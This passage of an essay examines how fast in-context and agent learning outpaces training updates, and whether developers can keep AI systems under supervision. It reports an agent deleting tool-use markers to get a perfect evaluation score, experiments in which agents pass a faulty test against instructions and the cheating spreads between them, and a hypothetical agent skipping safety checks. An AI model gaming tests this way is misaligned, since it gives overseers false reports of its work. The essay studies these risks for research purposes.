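Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens when a system improves its instructions and its weights together. They call the weights "slow" and the instructions "fast", and their method alternates between the two:

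1. A search program tries out different prompts with the current model. A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, criticizes the failed attempts in words and proposes better prompts. The program keeps four or eight that do well on different problems.
2. The model then goes through six weight updates by reinforcement learning. For each problem, it makes an equal number of attempts with each prompt.
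3. The search starts again from the surviving prompts, using the updated model.

The main experiments used models with eight billion parameters and three tasks: predicting what a program will output, solving maths problems, and checking claims that require several pieces of evidence. The combined method matched the best score of ordinary reinforcement learning with a third as many weight updates on the program and fact-checking tasks, and about 70% as many on maths. The prompt search also uses computation, so these ratios don't measure the total saving in computation.

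The combined method also seemed to have a higher ceiling. Tiwari and colleagues fitted a curve to each training run and estimated where it would level off. The estimates for the combined method were 47.4% against 43.0% for program outputs, 49.2% against 46.4% for maths and 25.0% against 17.3% for fact-checking.

Another experiment produced something close to the Baldwin effect. The model had to find a path between two points in a network, and at first it almost never succeeded. With so few successes to reinforce, scores under ordinary reinforcement learning stayed near zero for about 250 updates. With prompt search, they began to rise after about 50. The criticism showed where each path had gone wrong, and the new prompts solved a few problems, which gave the optimizer successes to reinforce. Learning helped Hinton and Nowlan's organisms in much the same way, by letting selection favor genes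 that were only partly right.

There are also hints of the hiding effect in the fact-checking results. The trained weights scored 21.2% with the evolved prompts but only 11.6% with the original prompt, and the evolved prompts scored 10.6% with the original weights. Much of the improvement therefore stayed in the prompts, which left less pressure on the weights to change. On maths, almost all of the improvement was in the weights, which raised the score from 20.0% to 47.2%.

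Keeping the weights closer to their starting values helped when the task changed. In one run, Tiwari and colleagues switched tasks every 200 updates. On the second task, predicting program outputs, ordinary reinforcement learning improved by 2.6 percentage points and the combined method by 21.3. In another test, a model first trained on maths with ordinary reinforcement learning almost completely failed to learn fact-checking, while one first trained on maths with the combined method learned it nearly as well as a fresh model.

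The "fast" loop in these experiments completes one search for every six weight updates. Each search involves many trials, but new prompts arrive less often than new weights. The loop learns quickly because a written criticism contains more information than a score. In the earlier formula, n × v, much of the benefit seems to come from v, the value of each update, rather than n, the number of updates.

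### Keeping what a model learns in context

A model normally loses what it has learned in context when the conversation or attempt ends, just as an animal's learning dies with it. In January 2025, Byrnes considered this a major limitation of publicly available models. They could build on their own conclusions only during training or within a context window, the text a model can take in at once. Byrnes thought that the context window was far more limited than changes to the weights, and that training was partly tied to what people already knew. Byrnes also saw nothing in these models comparable to a person's ability to drop a mistaken belief from permanent memory, so they lacked at least one of the three ingredients of open-ended progress.

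Developers have since found several ways around this limitation. The simplest is to keep text. When the history of a *Li²SAO* agent is about to exceed its window of 128K tokens, the system compresses the history so that the agent can continue. Agents can also save notes and files for later sessions. Each note then counts as one inner update, and the agent can write any number of notes before its weights next change.

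Some agents preserve what they learn by rewriting the software that runs them, without changing the underlying model's weights. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the results and keep successful changes for later generations. A more recent research agent, AIDE², also repeatedly edits and evaluates its own code. Here the inner update is a tested edit, and the outer update is a new set of weights for the model. A thousand successful edits could accumulate between outer updates, since each version of the code starts from an earlier one, and the system can use the tests to discard bad ideas along the way.

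Experience can also shape the weights indirectly, through new training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that DeepSeek collects working sessions from its employees and outside partners, and picks out those where the task was very complex or the model did badly. Other agents turn these sessions into tasks, build a place to run them, write tests, and remove anything that would give away the solution. The next model therefore inherits mainly problems to practise on, and has to find the answers again.

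DeepSeek also passes on abilities more directly. It merges the weights from several reinforcement learning runs to make the starting point for the next, much as sexual reproduction combines useful genes from different animals. In the last stage of training, the final model learns from the outputs of more than 40 teacher models. Tiwari and colleagues tried a basic form of this approach by training the weights to reproduce what the improved prompts achieved. In that experiment, performance levelled off below that of their combined method, which keeps some of the learning outside the weights.

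Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, show how much agents can accumulate without being trained during the work. They gave ready-made coding agents a research area, access to papers and computing tools, and an instruction to make real progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and computer-checked proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. Their results were kept in files that other agents could read, and a fresh agent reviewed each result.

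Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked, but estimate that a full review would take them months. So the agents could generate and keep ideas faster than people could judge them. Byrnes's 2025 description no longer fits systems like this, although a correction in an agent's files still doesn't remove the mistaken belief from the model's weights.

### Teams of agents and the Navier–Stokes proof

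When agents share what they find, one agent's learning can reach the others within minutes. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) compares teams of agents with agents working alone on a materials physics problem. All the agents had the same instructions, quota and tools. On one version of the problem, a team of five scored 16.29, while two agents working alone scored 3.60 and 7.45. Five agents have more chances than two to find a good solution, so sharing may not explain the whole difference.

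Team size alone had a less consistent effect. On another version of the problem, teams of 5, 18 and 48 agents reached 7.06, 10.56 and 10.76, but a separate campaign with 18 agents reached only 4.39. The study attributes the teams' success to searching broadly, combining ideas and building on each other's findings, and the last two depend on sharing.

Teams of AI agents have also produced major results in mathematics. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that an unreleased Claude model from Anthropic worked on the Riemann hypothesis in summer 2026. It generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and wrote about 31 million tokens. It raised the share of certain zeros proven to lie on the hypothesis's critical line from about 42% to more than 66%.

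OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a far larger effort by AI agents. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speeds. The agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output.

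The 88-hour result cannot be credited to the inner loop alone, because the model's weights changed during the run. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, four days before the agents started, and continued while they worked. When a further-trained version became available, OpenAI moved the agents to it. OpenAI does not say how much the new weights contributed, and it ran no comparison with agents that kept the old ones.

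People and other systems also helped the agents build on their findings. About 100 agents first spent roughly 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later, staff used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group of agents and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof received such guidance. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by mathematicians at OpenAI.

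The run therefore combined fast work in context, shared results, human direction and at least one change from the outer loop. It is strong evidence that a group of agents can accumulate ideas over several days, something Byrnes had found missing in early 2025. It doesn't show what the same agents would have achieved with fixed weights. Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms are a clearer example of progress without training, though their results are far more modest.

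### How close the loops come to a billion

The table gives the largest number of inner updates that could follow one another, without adding up those that happened in parallel.

| Loop | One inner update | One outer update | Inner updates in series per outer update | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning in pretraining | Reading a token | Optimizer step | Up to 65,536, later up to 1,048,576 | Only what the optimizer puts into the weights |
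| Computer-use attempt in reinforcement learning | One turn | Change to the weights | Up to 100 turns, or 204,800 written tokens | What the score leads the optimizer to reinforce |
| Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning | Training step on one task | Change to the starting weights | A few, with 10–40 times the outer loop's computation | The improved starting weights, but not the trained copies |
| Layer that adapts while reading | Change to the layer's matrix | Optimizer step | Up to the number of tokens in the sequence | Nothing in the matrix |
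| Prompt search alternating with weight training | One complete search | Optimizer step | One-sixth | The best prompts |
| Agent that keeps notes or edits its code | A note or a tested edit | New weights for the model | No fixed limit | Notes and successful edits |
| Navier–Stokes team | Writing a token | New version of the model | About 13 million per agent over the whole run, which included a change of version | Messages, pooled findings and the proof |

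None of the loops with a measured ratio reaches Pope's figure. A million-token sequence in pretraining falls short by a factor of about 950, and the computer-use agent's longest attempt falls short by a factor of nearly 5,000. Both counts are generous because they treat every token as an update.

Counting serial and parallel updates separately makes a large difference for the Navier–Stokes run. Its 130 billion tokens are 130 times Pope's billion, but 10,000 agents produced them, so each agent averaged 13 million, about 1/77 of Pope's figure. Messages let one agent continue from another's result, but they can't make the chain of steps much longer than one agent could write in the same 88 hours. The average is rough because some agents joined late and some probably wrote more than others.

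But the ratio could reach a billion once training stops. Most deployed models keep the same weights for weeks or months, so the outer loop makes no updates while the inner loop continues. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 41 tokens a second on average. At that rate, a single agent with fixed weights would write a billion tokens in a little over nine months. If its context window held a million tokens, it would fill the window about a thousand times, and it could carry information from one window to the next only through its notes, its code or other agents.

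## Whether training can keep track of a faster loop inside it

An outer loop *tracks* the loop inside it when it observes what that loop does and corrects it before its behaviour has changed much. Whether training can track an agent that writes a billion tokens between one set of weights and the next depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes while it writes them.

If each inner update can move the behaviour at most a distance v, and the outer loop acts after every G inner updates, the behaviour can move at most v × G between corrections. Many learners stop changing long before they reach that limit. For example, a crocodile that already refuses toads will behave the same way after another thousand baits. If an inner loop settles after moving the behaviour a total distance R, the behaviour can move no further than R between corrections, however large G becomes.

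*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) uses "slack" for the room an inner learner has before the outer loop corrects it. Slack arises when corrections are far apart, when they are based on very little information, or when they never reach whatever caused the behaviour. Natural selection leaves a great deal of slack in all three ways.

### When a faster inner loop is easier to steer

Mathematicians have a theory of paired loops that run at different speeds, and in it a wide gap between them is an advantage. Let x be what the inner loop adjusts and y what the outer loop adjusts. At each step

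x(next) = x + a × (f(x, y) + noise)

y(next) = y + b × (g(x, y) + noise)

where f and g give the direction each loop wants to move in, and a and b are the sizes of their steps. In *Stochastic approximation with two time scales* (1997), Vivek Borkar gave conditions under which such a pair reaches a joint solution. The steps shrink over time, but slowly enough that each loop can still travel any distance. They also have to shrink fast enough for the noise to average out, which means that the sums of a² and b² stay finite. Finally, b/a has to fall towards zero.

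For example, at step n the inner loop could use a step size of a = 1/n^0.6 and the outer loop b = 1/n. The inner loop's step size is then about 250 times the outer loop's after a million steps, and about 4,000 times after a billion. Making many inner updates for each outer update has a similar effect.

A heating system shows why the gap helps. Let y be the setting of a dial and x the temperature of a room. The room heads for a temperature of 2y, and its owner wants 10 degrees. Both start at zero, and

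x(next) = x + 0.5 × (2y − x)

y(next) = y + 0.01 × (10 − x)

At each step, the room's temperature moves half of the remaining way to the temperature that the dial setting produces, so it closes 99% of the gap in seven steps. The dial moves by less than 0.7 in that time. The owner therefore nearly always sees the temperature that the current setting produces, and can treat the room as a rule that turns a setting of y into a temperature of 2y. The remaining error shrinks by about 2% a step, and the dial settles at 5.

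If the two rates are swapped, the room closes 1% of its distance to the dial's setting at each step, while the owner moves the dial by half the error. The room's temperature then swings between about 0 and 20 degrees forever, because the owner changes each setting before the room has responded to it.

Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis applied the same idea to actor–critic methods, a form of reinforcement learning in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how good they are. The critic learns faster than the actor, so its estimates are nearly right for the actor's current behavior, and the actor can improve by following them.

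In this theory, a billion inner updates per outer update are no harder to manage than a thousand, as long as the inner loop settles at a point that depends only on the outer loop's current setting. Some in-context learning fits that description. For example, a model that reads a few pages of an unusual programming language picks up the notation and then changes little, however many more pages it reads.

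### How an outer loop loses track

Other inner loops never settle. A research agent that builds on its own notes can keep changing for as long as it runs, so the number of updates matters again. Suppose each note shifts the agent's behaviour by a thousandth of what its developers would tolerate. If every shift goes in the same direction, the agent reaches that limit after 1,000 notes, so a correction after 500 comes in time but one after 5,000 comes far too late. If the shifts go in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the agent would typically need about a million notes to reach the limit. The same speed gap can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on whether the shifts keep going in one direction.

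Results that outlast the scored period cause a different problem. For example, an agent might skip a slow safety check during a one-hour task and save a note advising later agents to do the same. This raises its score because it finishes sooner. The optimizer's data on the inner loop covers only that hour, so when the harm appears weeks later in another agent's session, nothing connects that agent's failure to the attempt that produced the note.

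An outer loop that scores only the beginning of a task can go wrong even when nothing persists after the task ends. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. Their inner loop was the ordinary training of a small neural network, and their outer loop tuned the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Such an outer loop can need thousands of updates, each requiring another stretch of training. To limit the computation, researchers usually scored only the first few hundred steps and hoped that the chosen settings would also suit much longer runs.

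Wu and colleagues first studied a mathematical problem with 1,000 dimensions, which behaves like a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Large steps make good progress along the floor but bounce between the sides. Cutting the step size stops the bouncing and improves the result at once, but it also nearly stops progress along the floor. They compared three ways of choosing the step sizes, along with a related setting called momentum:

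| How the outer loop chose the settings | Expected loss at the end (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best for the next step, every time | 63.86 |
| Best fixed settings for the whole run | 42.19 |
| Best schedule for the whole run of 250 steps | 4.25 |

The best schedule kept the step size large for the first 50 steps, while the loss on the steep sides hardly fell, and then reduced it. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise from the problem, choosing each step size only for its immediate effect did just as well as planning the whole run. Looking only a short way ahead was harmful when early results were a poor guide to later ones.

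The same bias appeared in a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule that gave the best results at 100 steps led to a loss more than a thousand times higher than the schedule chosen for the full 20,000. The networks differed less in how many digits they got wrong, but the one with the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

A better outer loop would not have helped. Wu and colleagues gave theirs more computation than would be practical, so that it would optimize its short-term objective thoroughly, and they warn that improving such a method could make the final network worse. A strong outer loop would reach the setting that scores best on its objective, even where a weak one might have stopped at a good setting by accident.

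These networks were tiny, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the bias in today's training. But a coding agent rewarded for passing tests within an hour faces a similar conflict between quick results and code that people can still maintain a year later. The conflict doesn't arise when only short-run results matter, as in systems built to learn a new task from a few examples.

The situation can also change between updates, as it does for a slowly breeding animal in a changing climate. A deployed model with fixed weights gets no correction until the next version, so it falls further behind for as long as the situation keeps changing.

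### More search towards the wrong target

In all of these cases, the outer loop has too little information or acts too late. An outer loop that acts quickly and has enough information can still measure the wrong thing. Lo and Zhao prove what happens in that case in their model of inherited learning and search.

Take the birds that should build 80% of their nests high because 80% of years are wet. Suppose that whatever judges their attempts treats 70% as ideal. Each generation, the birds try out variants, keep the one closest to 70% and learn towards 70%. The theorem has three parts. Measured against the mistaken target, the birds improve at exactly the rate they would have achieved with the right one, and extra variants make them improve faster. Their true shortfall in growth does not disappear, however. If p is the right proportion and m the mistaken one, it approaches

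p × ln(p/m) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

With p at 0.8 and m at 0.7, that is about 0.026 a generation. The population can recover if some birds still build 80% of their nests high. Their descendants eventually take over, because natural selection depends on how many chicks survive, not on the mistaken judge.

If learning closes a tenth of the remaining distance to the wrong target each generation, the birds cover 99% of the original distance in about 44 generations. If they also search, trying one variant a generation that can close up to half of the remaining distance, they take about 11. But if only one bird in 10,000 still builds correctly at the start, its descendants typically need 300 to 350 generations to become the majority, with or without the search. If the error were smaller, with the target at 79%, those descendants would need more than 25,000 generations, although the loss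 in each generation would be tiny.

The recovery requires some lineage that has kept the right behaviour and some way to score real results independently of the faulty evaluator. An AI project may lack both, as it does when the developer builds every new agent from the one with the highest test score.

Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents edit their own code. The system marked genuine tool use in its logs so that an evaluator could detect invented results. One agent achieved a perfect score by removing the markers. The outer loop scored the agent promptly and kept its change, so a narrower speed gap would not have prevented this.

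### Supervision and the lesson of evolution

The dispute over whether human history is a warning for AI is largely about how well developers can keep track of the systems they train. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes natural selection as an outer loop that hardly tracks the learning inside it, because it never intervenes during an animal's life.

Pope argues that a developer would have to make three mistakes at once to repeat the human surge for the same reasons. The developer would have to build an inner learner whose training goal includes nothing about what people want, give it about a billion times more optimization power than the outer loop, and run it with no supervision, limits or intervention. Pope compares this to a car manufacturer using landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other manufacturers would learn nothing from that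 about how to build fuel tanks.

In Pope's view, AI developers have no reason to make these mistakes. They can score a model's behaviour throughout training and change what it learns from. Even a developer with no interest in safety has a reason to avoid so large an imbalance, because it wastes computation.

Pope accepts that AI might advance very fast in two other ways, by doing AI research or by seeking out training data that gives it new abilities, for example through rapid cycles of biological experiments. Pope expects both to be easier to manage than the human surge, because developers can already test early forms of them. As evidence, Pope lists eight methods for making models behave as intended and eleven advances in capability, such as better ways to spread training across many chips, and expects no pair of them to conflict badly. The main exception is methods that depend on the internal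 structure of a particular kind of network.

Pope considers the data route riskier because a model's values come mostly from its data. Training a model to act a certain way in one situation mainly makes it act that way in similar situations, which is reassuring. But the longer-term effects of training each model on the previous model's output are harder to predict.

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that these two routes recreate the human situation. AI systems that do AI research resemble people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that choose their own data resemble parents and schools preparing lessons for children. Both activities are part of human culture, which on Pope's own account caused the surge in human capability.

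Mowshowitz also rejects the three conditions as a test. He argues that an inner learner is dangerous whether or not anyone built it deliberately. It has to be better than the outer loop only at the tasks that matter, which doesn't necessarily require a factor of a billion, and supervision may fail even when it is present.

Mowshowitz points out, for example, that natural selection has always acted as a check on human culture. Groups whose customs left them with few children, such as monastic orders, stayed small. This check worked better when culture changed slowly. Now that customs change a great deal within a lifetime, far more people live in cultures with very low birth rates. Selection still acts on culture, but it fails to keep track because culture changes again before the correction has much effect.

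Pope replies that the human surge is evidence of a general tendency towards surges only if it would have been unlikely without that tendency. Pope thinks the surge was almost certain once people could pass on what they learned, whatever is true of optimizers in general. More optimization also has different effects in AI development and in human history. In AI development it continues the existing trend, whereas in human history optimization increased about a billionfold nearly all at once.

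This answers the claim that human history makes an AI surge likely, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that developers will lose track, because that can happen without a surge like the human one. In the theory of paired loops, an inner loop that runs a billion times faster is harmless if it settles, while one that runs a hundred times faster can be too fast if it doesn't, so Mowshowitz is right that no particular ratio marks the danger. Pope is right that an optimizer that can reinforce or discourage each action in an attempt has far better means of tracking the inner loop than natural selection had. But those means work only during training, and agents can now do research for weeks with fixed weights.

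Neither side has decisive evidence on whether present experiments are a good guide. Mowshowitz argues that tests on current systems cannot settle how methods will work on more capable ones, because the worry is that the methods will fail as capability grows. Pope can point to methods that have lasted through many changes in how developers build models.

### A designer who stays away for 100,000 years

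Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training and instead tells a story about a designer called Ev, who creates the human brain 100,000 years ago and wants each person to leave as many descendants as possible. Ev gives people drives meant to bring this about, such as a dislike of injury and a taste for sugar, and adjusts them after watching trial groups in Africa. Ev then leaves and comes back in 2025.

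People still have the drives that Ev installed, but they use them in ways Ev would have struggled to foresee. They satisfy their taste for sugar with ice cream and their urge to explore with video games. They also alter drives they dislike, with drugs that suppress hunger or contraceptives that separate sex from having children. Their brains are much the same as before, but they have generated ideas, kept the ones that worked and built on them, which has given them choices that did not exist in Ev's trials.

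Ev has also designed wasps and trees, and always returns after 5,000 generations. Ev is sometimes surprised, usually because the climate changed or a new species arrived. Humans are the most surprising case because they changed their own situation. Byrnes expects that Ev would be even more shocked after another 100,000 years, because the process that keeps producing new situations is still running. He uses this to argue against Pope's view that the human surge came from culture releasing a stock of unused learning once.

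The number of brain updates hardly matters in this story. If Ev had checked on people every year and adjusted their drives, the same brains learning at the same speed might have turned out quite differently. Byrnes therefore treats real-time supervision as the most important advantage AI developers could have over Ev, and gives less weight to tests before release. Ev ran such tests, but they could not include situations that people had not yet created.

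Optimists reply that people usually find it much easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to engineer a dangerous virus can still object to making one. They argue that a model that has learned what people want could therefore apply that knowledge to new situations, and ask when it is unsure. Two of them, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace, add that Ev should be fairly pleased, since people have not died out and most still want children. Byrnes replies that whether Ev is pleased depends on details of Ev's goals that the story doesn't specify, but that Ev would be surprised either way.

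Byrnes is less confident that people will keep supervising. Today they take part in most steps of their work with an AI model, partly because it depends on them. An AI that could judge and accumulate ideas alone would be more productive without them, so its users would have good reason to let it run, and developers would then be in Ev's position by choice.

A commenter on *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* argues that measuring the slack would not settle the disagreement. People who share Pope's view would become much more worried if the slack were large, but a small slack would not reassure people who share Soares's view, because they also doubt that developers can and will use their chances to intervene. The post itself suggests training one agent with frequent feedback and another with sparse feedback, then comparing how well their good behaviour carries over to a new situation.

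### Cheating that spreads while the weights stay fixed

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how much behaviour can change between training updates. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty visible test that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code aimed at particular tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail, or stop and report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, all running on released models whose weights did not change.

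Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Working alone, 7% of its agents cheated. When agents worked in teams and could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. One example was usually enough, as a later experiment with three models showed:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
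|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's starting figure was high because the team instructions included a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

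Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid thinks agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, which explains why the same code spread much less when it was not labeled as accepted. Vaid also thinks agents copied rejected cheats because even those showed a way to pass a test that no honest program can pass.

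Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did, and marked nothing as accepted. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

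A developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna one agent at a time would have measured 7% and had little warning of what a team might do. The optimizer made no updates, so it could not have corrected the change as it happened. The speed gap was small, since each agent could use its tools at most 20 times, but reading one teammate's entry was enough to turn a mostly honest agent into one that nearly always cheated. In terms of v × G, the behaviour changed a lot because v was large.

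The change mostly disappeared once the examples were gone, because the weights had not changed. When agents who had seen an accepted cheat received a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, they cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory or a training set. If the faulty test supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, the optimizer would strengthen the cheating, as expected from the theorem about wrong targets.

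Other agents could correct the behaviour as fast as it spread. When the record showed one cheat with no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, and two after a second warning. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents cheated when the warning came after the system had already accepted the cheat, compared with 20% when the same warning was about an unlabelled cheat.

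The experiments are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Agents in ordinary use may come across accepted cheats less often, and the results for Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that the effect depends heavily on the model.

### Developers as the slowest loop

An optimizer can correct an agent only according to the score it receives, and people decide what the score measures. Developers are therefore another outer loop around the training of the weights. Their updates, such as repairing a faulty test, changing a reward or withdrawing a model, often take weeks or months.

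Suppose a developer needs ten weeks to find and repair a flaw in its evaluations, but starts training a new model every eight weeks. Each model then starts training before the developer has repaired the flaw that the previous model revealed. If the developer started a new model every fourteen weeks instead, it could finish the repair first without working any faster.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Both delays give people more time to act between changes in the models, but they do not slow agents that are already running.

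Lo and Zhao recommend slowing or suspending self-improvement when AI systems change faster than people can assess their safety. They also propose limits on how widely systems may search for improvements without human involvement, and on the use of unverified improvements. Extra time would not have helped the birds with the wrong target, which would only have stayed at 70% for longer. Developers also need evidence from outside the evaluator they are checking, such as how an agent's code performs after it leaves the test.
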